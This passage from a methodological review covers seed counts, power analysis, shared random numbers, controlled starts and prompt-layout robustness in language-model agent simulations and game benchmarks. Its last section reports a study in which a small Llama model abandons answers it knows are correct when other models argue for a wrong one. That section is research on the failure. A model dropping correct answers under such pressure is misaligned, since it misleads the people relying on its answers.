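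The researchers ran each regime with five seeds and compared every pair of regimes on five measures, for a total of 15 tests. Every run under full governance scored higher than every unrestricted run on autonomy, integrity, fairness, and a combined score that multiplies these three by the rate of cooperation. This is the strongest result possible with five runs per regime, but its p-value of 0.0079 rose to 0.12 after correction for the 15 tests.

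The averages were between 4.9 and 10.7 standard deviations apart. Even for the smallest gap, a t-test gives a p-value below 0.001 after correction, provided that the results are roughly normally distributed. The rank test failed because, with five seeds per regime, its smallest possible p-value was above the significance threshold. A sixth seed per regime would have lowered that minimum to 0.0022, which is below the threshold.

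Five seeds were too few to distinguish full governance from the fixed rules because their combined scores were only 1.0 standard deviation apart (p = 0.22 before correction). Detecting a gap of that size takes about 16 seeds per regime for a single test, or about 29 when corrected for 15 tests.

Model rankings involve even more comparisons. Ten models form 45 pairs, so the significance threshold drops to 0.0011. The rank test can't reach that threshold with fewer than seven runs per model, and detecting a gap of one standard deviation takes about 34 runs per model. Researchers can avoid most of these extra runs by naming one main comparison beforehand and treating the rest as exploratory.

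### Ten models, five games and 300 seeds

In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) measured how many seeds it takes to rank models in games. They note that about five repetitions make results much more stable in ordinary question-answering tests. They expected games to need more because an opponent's choices add noise.

They tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, playing every pairing with 300 seeds in each of five two-player games:

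- In Cournot duopoly, two firms choose how much to produce, and their total output sets the price.
- In Chicken, both players choose whether to dare or to give way, and both lose badly if both dare.
- In Stag Hunt, players earn most if both cooperate, but each can take a smaller prize safely alone.
- In a Vickrey auction, the highest sealed bid wins and the winner pays the second-highest bid.
- In Colonel Blotto, players divide a budget among several battlefields.

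Each seed was a single round. Mammadli and colleagues compared the games using a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the gap between the best and worst models' average scores, divided by the average score over all models. For the noise, they divided the standard deviation of each model's score across seeds by that model's average score, then averaged the results over the models. The values marked "about" in the table were calculated from the published average scores.

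| Game | Signal | Noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cournot duopoly | about 1.5 | 1.54 | about 1.0 |
| Chicken | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Vickrey auction | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| Colonel Blotto | about 0.04 | 0.09 | about 0.5 |

The ratio is roughly the number of standard deviations between the best and the worst model. By the first formula, separating these two would take about 16 seeds in Cournot duopoly, 40 in Chicken and 60 in the auction. Models in the middle of the ranking are closer together, so separating them takes many more seeds. In Stag Hunt, seven of the ten models averaged between 72.7 and 77.2 points out of 100, each with a margin of error of almost 3 points, so even 300 seeds weren't enough to tell which was best.

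### Agreement on the ranking

Mammadli and colleagues then tested how well smaller experiments reproduce the 300-seed ranking. They repeatedly drew subsets of different sizes from the 300 seeds and counted the pairs of models that came out in the same order as with all 300. Agreement reached 95% with 20 seeds in Cournot duopoly but only with 200 in Colonel Blotto, where nearly all the models spread their budget evenly and scored almost the same.

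Games with a higher signal-to-noise ratio also tended to show better agreement, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.85 with 75 or more seeds. These correlations are based on only five games, which gives them p-values of 0.07 to 0.10.

Agreement of 95% doesn't mean that 95% of the pairs are in the right order, because the smaller samples are drawn from the same 300 seeds. A sample of 200 shares most of its data with the ranking it is compared with. The 300-seed ranking is also partly due to luck, especially in Colonel Blotto. For models that are practically tied, a better use of 200 seeds is to report an upper limit on the gap between them.

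### Why detection levels off near 150

The second analysis doesn't treat the 300-seed ranking as the truth. It calculates the minimum detectable difference between two models that each play *K* seeds against the same *M* opponents:

δ = 2.80 × √((ω² + σ_A²/*K* + σ_B²/*K*) / *M*)

Here σ_A and σ_B measure how much each model's score against a given opponent varies between seeds, and ω measures how much the gap between the two models varies between opponents. The share of the 45 pairs with a detectable gap stopped rising at around 150 seeds. In some games, the gaps for some pairs remained undetectable even with all 300 seeds.

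δ plateaus because more seeds shrink only the two terms divided by *K* and leave ω² unchanged. With eight shared opponents, δ can never fall below 2.80 × ω / √8, or about 0.99ω. Once seed noise is small compared with ω, only adding opponents can lower δ much further. The plateau therefore doesn't mean that 150 seeds are enough to compare any two models. More seeds also can't make up for testing only one wording of the rules.

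These numbers don't transfer directly to agent societies. A single round between two players leaves no time for reputations to form or for an early accident to spread. The scores also measure payoffs, which need not reflect cooperation. A long run may be less noisy than a single round because it averages many decisions, or noisier because feedback amplifies early differences. The same paper includes matches of 300 rounds, in which a program learns which model to send to play. To limit costs, the researchers ran each of these matches with one seed, and they warn that their noise analysis doesn't directly apply to these longer matches.

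### How many runs recent studies use

Recent simulations use between five and 300 runs per condition, and the choice often depends more on cost than on statistical power. Hansen and colleagues used five because they had limited computing resources, and they list low statistical power as a limitation.

Zhao, Li and Shirado (2026) used a power analysis to set the sample size in *Model Capacity Frontier*, which simulated about 12,000 people leaving a graduation ceremony. They compared a conventional crowd model with two versions in which a language model chose where people went. They ran each version once with each of 16 matched settings for parameters such as walking speed. Because they didn't repeat any setting with a different seed, the design can't separate the model's randomness from the effect of the settings.

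Zhao and colleagues chose 16 settings because the weakest effect in their pilot was 0.90 standard deviations of the paired differences, and they wanted 80% power after correcting for three measures. The normal-approximation formula for matched pairs gives 13, which rises to 16 because the standard deviation has to be estimated. Planning around a pilot effect is risky because the estimate is uncertain. If the true effect were 0.60, 16 settings would give only about 40% power.

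| Runs per condition | Study | What one run simulates | Why this number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Hansen and colleagues | Five agents over 30 rounds | Limited computing resources |
| 5 | de Curtò and de Zarzà | 80 agents that follow an equation | To check that a one-seed result repeats |
| 16 | Zhao and colleagues | A crowd of about 12,000 | Power analysis based on a pilot |
| 30 | Tomašević and colleagues | A forum over 30 days | To allow statistical comparison with 30 real periods |
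| 100 | Willis and colleagues | 512 users over 2,000 generations | Runs need no model calls, since the strategies are already code |
| 300 | Mammadli and colleagues | Two players, one round | Twice the number at which detection levelled off |

The reason given for Willis and colleagues is inferred from their design. The two largest counts come from studies whose runs need very little compute, and experiments in which models interact over many rounds tend to have the smallest counts.

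Reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, had the same debate earlier. In 2018, Henderson and colleagues split ten runs of one algorithm into two groups of five and got significantly different learning curves, though only the seeds differed. The same year, Colas and colleagues used power analysis to choose the number of seeds. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues argued that computationally demanding benchmarks had led researchers to do too few runs, and recommended reporting intervals instead of single scores.

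### Deciding on a number without stopping at a pleasing result

Most researchers don't know in advance how much outcomes will vary between runs of a new society, so they may be tempted to add runs until the p-value falls below 0.05. Each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. If two models don't differ and a researcher tests all the data so far after each of five equal batches of runs, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14%. With ten tests, it is about 19%.

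A pilot avoids this problem if the researcher uses it only to plan:

1. Before the first run, write down the estimand, the test, what counts as cooperation or collapse, and the smallest difference that would matter in practice.
2. Run about ten pilot runs per model. Plot them to see whether outcomes have two peaks, and calculate the standard deviation within each model, but don't use the gap between the models.
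3. Calculate the number of runs from that spread and the smallest difference that matters. If the outcomes have two peaks, use the formula for proportions with the correction for Fisher's test.
4. Set the pilot aside, complete all the planned runs with fresh randomness, and test once.

The pilot needs around ten runs because smaller pilots estimate the spread very poorly. From the five Claude runs, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of first-generation giving is 2.5 to 12 points, assuming the runs are normally distributed. The number of runs per model needed to detect a 2-point gap, estimated at 70, could therefore be anywhere from 25 to about 570. Even with ten pilot runs, the true number could range from half to more than three times the estimate, so it is sensible to plan for more spread than the pilot shows.

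One early look at the results is acceptable if the plan allows for it. For example, the researcher could plan to stop after five of the main runs per model if all of one model's societies cooperate and none of the other's do. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.0079 for that result. If the final test uses a threshold of 0.042 instead of 0.05, the total risk of a false alarm stays below 5%. The experiment would stop early about 60% of the time if the two models cooperate in 95% and 5% of runs, but less than 3% of the time if the rates are 60% and 20%.

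If the planned number of seeds exceeds the budget, the researcher can aim to detect only larger differences, choose an estimand that varies less between runs, or use matched runs, which can require fewer seeds. Running as many seeds as the budget allows is also reasonable, as long as the researcher reports the minimum detectable difference with the result.

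## Shared seeds, controlled starts and varied wording

Researchers who can't do more runs can still learn more from each one. When two models run with the same pairings and personas, luck that affects both cancels out in the difference between their results. Researchers can also set the first strategies by hand to test directly whether early giving determines how a society ends up. Spreading the runs over several wordings of the prompt makes them less likely to mistake a quirk of one wording for a property of the model.

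### How much shared seeds can save

Suppose a researcher runs two models with the same *n* seeds and, for each seed, subtracts one model's result from the other's. The variance of the average difference is

variance = (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2*r*σ₁σ₂) / *n*

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two models' results and *r* is the correlation between results that share a seed. With separate seeds *r* is zero and the last term disappears. If both models vary equally, the variance is proportional to 1 − *r*, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of seeds needed. Simulation researchers call this method common random numbers.

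The table shows how many seeds a t-test needs to detect a gap of half a standard deviation with 80% power.

| Design | Seeds per model |
|---|---|
| Separate seeds | 64 |
| Shared seeds, *r* = −0.3 | 84 |
| Shared seeds, *r* = 0 | 65 |
| Shared seeds, *r* = 0.5 | 34 |
| Shared seeds, *r* = 0.8 | 15 |
| Shared seeds, *r* = 0.9 | 9 |

Sharing seeds does not make the comparison more precise when the two models' results are uncorrelated. The paired test then needs one more seed, because it estimates the spread from *n* differences instead of 2*n* separate results. If the correlation is negative, seeds that give one model higher results tend to give the other lower ones, and sharing seeds makes the comparison less precise.

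Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured how strongly results correlate when a simulated economy is run with and without a universal basic income on the same seeds. Its agents, a government and 100 households, learn by trial and error and use no language model. Sharma used 22 shared seeds for each of three government objectives: raising output, reducing inequality, or both. The correlation was 0.92 to 0.99 for output per person and 0.68 to 0.96 for wealth inequality.

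When the government pursued both goals, the basic income lowered the Gini index of wealth by 0.039 on a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1. The paired 95% confidence interval was 0.027 to 0.052. When Sharma analysed the same 44 runs as if they were unrelated, the interval included zero, extending from a reduction of 0.097 to an increase of 0.018. An unpaired study would have needed roughly 20 times as many runs for an equally narrow interval.

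Even with pairing, the intervals for the effects on wealth and income inequality both included zero when the government pursued output alone.

Sharma suggests that the correlations are so high because learning settles into one of a few distinct tax regimes, with the seed largely determining which one and the basic income only adjusting it. In support, two economies with the same seed typically differed in output by less than 15% of the usual variation between seeds. An agent society with two stable outcomes could behave similarly if the shared seed determined which outcome it reached. But near a threshold, a small difference between two models could lead to opposite outcomes despite the shared seed.

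### Less to gain when outcomes are yes or no

Matching seeds saves only a limited number of runs when comparing success rates, even if the match is as close as possible. If one model's societies cooperate in 60% of runs and another's in 20%, the closest match occurs when every seed that leads to cooperation in the second model also does so in the first. The outcomes still differ on 40% of seeds, and their correlation is only 0.41.

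An exact paired test uses only the seeds on which the models differ, and needs at least six such seeds, all favouring the same model, to give a p-value below 0.05. If every differing seed favours the stronger model, 19 seeds per model give 80% power, compared with about 28 for Fisher's test with separate seeds. For rates of 95% and 90%, pairing reduces the number needed from about 474 seeds per model to about 160. Actual savings would be smaller, because some seeds would favour the weaker model.

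### What two language models can share

In Sharma's economy, the seed governs all the randomness. Two different language models can't share the randomness of token sampling, even on a researcher's own machine, because they have different vocabularies and assign different probabilities, so the same random number yields unrelated words. When comparing models, the researcher can match only the random choices the simulation program makes: who meets whom, who acts as donor first, which personas the agents get, and which strategies they start with.

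If pairings and personas account for 10% of the variance between runs and token sampling accounts for the rest, the correlation between runs that share a seed can't be much above 0.1. Sharing seeds would then reduce the number of runs needed per model from 64 to about 59. Matching the starting strategies might reduce the number further, but it also changes what the comparison measures. If both models start from the same twelve strategies, the comparison leaves out how generous each model's own starting strategies would be, which may be the main difference between them.

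Reusing a seed doesn't guarantee that events match, either. An ordinary generator produces numbers in a fixed order, and Buffalo (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, warns that any change in the sequence of events shifts every later draw. If the program draws an extra random number whenever it replaces an unreadable answer, a single unreadable answer from one model would alter all later pairings in that model's run but not in the other's. Buffalo's remedy is to calculate each random number from the seed and an identifier for the event, such as "pairing, generation 3, round 5". The event then gets the same number in both runs, whatever happened before it.

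Ye and colleagues simulated a social network of 100 language-model agents, presenting the same personas either as a list or as prose. They ran both versions with the same 30 seeds and counted how often an agent made the same decision in both, a measure related to the correlation. GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action, such as a reply or a repost, 99.7% of the time, but directed it at the same agent in only 55% of decisions. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the figures were 66% and 14%.

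An agent that nearly always replies will make mostly the same choices under any seed, so high agreement doesn't necessarily come from the seed. These figures also can't show whether a run with an unusual outcome in one version had an unusual outcome in the other, which is what *r* measures.

Shared seeds also help little when results in one of the two conditions hardly vary. In the same paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with one version of its persona, so those runs must have been nearly alike. If the standard deviations of the two conditions were 5 and 35 points, even a perfect correlation would reduce the variance of the difference between them by only 28%.

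A small pilot can't settle how much sharing will reduce the number of seeds needed. If ten pairs of runs show a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.2 to 0.9. The cautious approach is to share whatever the program controls and analyse the results in pairs, but to plan the number of seeds as if the correlation were zero.

### Setting the first generation by hand

The Claude runs of 2024 suggested a threshold between 47% and 50% of first-generation giving, but nobody had set that giving deliberately. An experiment could do so in four steps:

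1. Have the model write several hundred opening strategies, and combine them into sets of twelve.
2. Let each set play the first generation several times. Keep four sets that average close to each of five levels: 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60%. Edit the percentages in some strategies if too few sets reach the outer levels.
3. Run each of the 20 sets ten times through all ten generations, with fresh randomness each time.
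4. Record average giving in every generation, and classify each run as cooperative or not by a criterion written down beforehand.

The experiment takes 200 runs, which would have cost about $2,040 at the 2024 price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With just one set per level, the researcher couldn't separate the effect of average giving from the effect of the particular strategies that produced it.

A standard way to analyse the outcomes is to fit an S-shaped curve for the probability of cooperation:

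*P*(*g*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*g* − *g*₀)))

Here *g* is the set's average giving in percent, *g*₀ is the level at which cooperation has an even chance, and *k* is the steepness. The table shows three possible patterns. In the first two, *g*₀ is 48.5%.

| First-generation giving | Sharp change (*k* = 1) | Gradual change (*k* = 0.1) | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | under 1% | 30% | 60% |
| 45% | 3% | 41% | 60% |
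| 50% | 82% | 54% | 60% |
| 55% | over 99% | 66% | 60% |
| 60% | over 99% | 76% | 60% |

With 40 runs per level, the patterns would be fairly easy to tell apart, provided that sets at the same level behave alike. But a steep curve alone wouldn't prove a threshold, because the curve would also be steep if giving rose from every start and only the higher starts reached the criterion within ten generations. The researcher also has to check whether giving rises or falls from each start.

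| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Giving falls from starts below a certain level and rises from starts above it | This model's societies have a threshold near that level |
| Giving rises from every start, but low starts finish lower | There is no threshold in this range, and low starts may just need more generations |
| Success becomes gradually more likely at higher levels | Early giving helps, but later luck can override it, or the threshold differs between sets |
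| Every level leads to the same mix of outcomes | Later events, such as the strategies of newcomers, decide the outcome |
| Sets with the same average end differently | The content of the strategies matters more than average giving |

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues used a simpler version of this design, starting their fishing societies with either altruistic or selfish beliefs. With five levels, researchers can also see where the outcome changes.

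A controlled start shows what follows from a given opening, but it doesn't show how often the model would produce that opening by itself. To estimate the overall success rate, the researcher has to weight the results at each starting level by how often that level occurs naturally. If natural starts vary as they did in the five Claude runs, about three quarters of them fall between 45% and 55%, so a second round of runs, at levels one percentage point apart, would be most useful in that range. If the researcher edits strategies to set the starting level, the model may also respond differently to a stingy strategy that it would never have written.

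### Giving one model's strategies to another

Opening strategies can also help explain why two models differ. Suppose model A's societies usually cooperate and model B's usually fail. A researcher can run each model with its own opening strategies and with the other's.

If B's societies succeed when they start with A's strategies, and A's fail when they start with B's, the difference lies in the starting strategies the two models write. If the outcome instead depends on which model plays, the difference arises later, either when agents interpret the record of past donations or when the model writes strategies for newcomers. To separate these two stages, one model could make all the donations while the other wrote the newcomers' strategies. With about 28 runs for each of the four basic combinations of starting strategies and playing model, the experiment could detect a difference between success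 rates of 60% and 20%.

In Vallinder's informal test with GPT-4o, cooperative personalities raised giving but produced no upward trend, which suggests that the later stages matter. However, personalities aren't strategies, so exchanging the strategies themselves would be a better test.

Alisch and colleagues did a transplant of this kind in their society of fifty agents, though they didn't measure cooperation. They created an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, whose answers to a set of personality tests were far outside the range of the others. They then combined an ordinary agent's persona with the authoritarian agent's accumulated memory, and the authoritarian persona with an ordinary agent's memory. Across twenty pairs of agents, exchanging either the persona or the memory moved the recipient about 60% of the way towards the donor's test results. Memory had a slightly larger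 effect than persona (p = 0.02).

The two effects add up to more than 100%, so they aren't separate shares of an agent's behaviour. Each agent writes its own memory, so that memory already reflects its persona. In another test, the researchers swapped the memory and conversation history of two agents and restarted the society. From its next turn, each of the two behaved as the other had before the swap.

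All twenty pairs used the same authoritarian donor, the same society and the same model, so the 60% figure may not hold elsewhere. But the result suggests that a Donor Game transplant should take place before the first round. After that, the original model would also have influenced the record of donations, and the researcher would have to move that record too.

### The same persona in three layouts

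Experiments that share seeds or control starting conditions normally keep the prompt fixed, but the prompt can matter more than either. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. Every agent had a persona with instructions to maximise its long-term payoff, look for exploitable patterns and adapt its strategy. The conditions differed only in whether the persona was laid out as plain sentences, a bulleted list or a table.

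The list lowered GPT-5.2's cooperation by 76 percentage points compared with plain sentences, but changed DeepSeek V3.2's by only about 1 point. The figures below come from the fuller paper Ye and colleagues published in October.

| Model | List compared with plain sentences | Table compared with plain sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 points | −14.3 points |
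| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 points | −36.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 points | −7.7 points |

Structured layouts did not consistently make agents less cooperative. GPT-5.2 reacted strongly to the list but hardly at all to the table. The table shifted DeepSeek V3.2's cooperation by almost 8 points, a sensitivity that a test using only the list would have missed.

The layouts also differ in emphasis. The list has a separate item telling the agent to stay strategic and competitive, while the plain version mentions competitiveness only at the end of a sentence. This could explain part of the shift, but probably not for GPT-5.2, because the table includes the same instruction and left cooperation almost unchanged.

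Agreement between copies of a model can also hide how sensitive each copy is. The table changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 59 points on average against four opponents that followed fixed rules, but by only about 1 point when two copies played each other. A test on the whole society would therefore have shown almost no effect of the table.

Thirty seeds were plenty to detect the largest of these effects, the 75-point drop (95% confidence interval 62 to 88). Smaller effects are less certain. In the social-network simulation with GPT-5.2, the May paper reports that showing agents more posts strengthened their tendency to interact with like-minded agents, and that making agents active more often had no significant effect. The October paper, also with 30 runs per condition, reports the opposite on both points. The May paper didn't correct for multiple tests, which may explain its positive finding,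 but the set-up or the model may also have changed between studies.

### Auditing a claim

Ye and colleagues propose TRAILS, a scheme for deciding which variations to test. It distinguishes changes to the simulated system, such as who meets whom or how much agents remember, from changes in how the prompt presents the same system, such as layout, names or the order of instructions. Researchers then fill in an audit card. They state their claim, choose the variations and models before seeing any results, define how much the results can shift without undermining the claim, and report the size of every shift. They then classify the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive.

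The classification depends on whether a variation is relevant to the claim. Layout has no counterpart in the social situation that the game represents, so a claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably counts as sensitive to implementation. In the social-network simulation, agents interacted mostly with like-minded others only if the initial network linked enough of them. A claim about such echo chambers is limited in scope because it holds only for some initial networks.

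Nobody can test every variation with several models and enough seeds. According to the May paper, exploratory work needs only modest checks, claims about mechanisms or policy need more, and researchers should start with the choices most likely to affect their particular claim. This is reasonable, but it relies on researchers to judge which choices matter, and few would have guessed that a list and a table would affect GPT-5.2 so differently.

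### Why more seeds can't fix the wording

Suppose a researcher tests *w* wordings with *s* runs each. Let τ be the standard deviation of average cooperation between wordings, and σ the standard deviation between runs with the same wording. If the wordings are a random sample of reasonable ones, the standard error of the overall average is

standard error = √(τ²/*w* + σ²/(*w* × *s*))

Adding runs per wording shrinks only the second term. The table shows different ways to divide 100 runs, with both standard deviations set to 20 percentage points.

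| Wordings | Runs per wording | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20.1 points |
| 5 | 20 | 9.2 points |
| 10 | 10 | 6.6 points |
| 50 | 2 | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 1 | 2.8 points |

Even 10,000 runs of a single wording would leave an error of 20 points. Ten wordings with ten runs each would reduce the error to a third of that with only 100 runs in total. A hundred wordings with one run each would be the most precise, but the researcher couldn't tell variation between wordings from variation between runs. Somebody also has to check that every wording means the same thing, which becomes harder as the number of wordings grows.

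The spread between wordings can be much larger than 20 points. Ye and colleagues tested three layouts, and the standard deviation of average cooperation across them is about 43 points for GPT-5.2 and 4 points for DeepSeek V3.2. Three layouts give only a rough estimate, but if 43 is about right, an average over ten wordings would still have a standard error of about 14 points for GPT-5.2.

For a claim about one exact prompt, such as the one a company plans to use, only the second term matters, and the error after 100 runs is 2 points.

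To compare two models, the researcher can use a crossed design, in which both models play with every wording. This removes any effect that a wording has on both models. Switching from plain sentences to the list changed cooperation by almost the same amount in GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the gap between them moved by only 2.5 points, but the gap between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 moved by 74 points. For a pair like the second, sharing the wordings removes very little of the variation, so the comparison needs many wordings. The researcher can also reuse the same seeds for every wording, which may further reduce the number of runs needed, depending on how much variation comes from the pairings and personas.

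If an AI writes all the rephrasings of a prompt, they may share its style and vary less than prompts written by different research groups. The standard error may then be small, but it covers only that narrow range of wording. A rephrasing that changes the incentives or the instructions creates a different game, and including it makes it unclear what the average measures.

### A jury whose seeds hardly matter

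In some multi-agent experiments, seeds have little effect. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) tested a small Llama model on 400 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly by itself. With each question, the model saw arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer, and the study measured how often it switched to that answer. The seed determined which of the three wrong options the other models defended.

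With three different seeds, the model switched its answer on 75.75%, 78.00% and 79.50% of questions, a standard deviation of 1.9 points. When the prompt presented the jury's arguments as the model's own earlier replies, the average rose from about 78% to 98%. This increase was about ten times the standard deviation between seeds, so one seed would have been enough to detect it.

The seeds matter so little because the jury's arguments are written in advance, the model always picks its most likely answer, and no answer affects the next question. Each result also averages 400 separate decisions. If the model switched on each question independently with a probability of 78%, the standard deviation between repetitions would be about 2.1 points, close to the observed 1.9. If all 400 decisions went the same way in each repetition, as they might in a society where agents copy one another, the standard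 deviation would be about 41 points.
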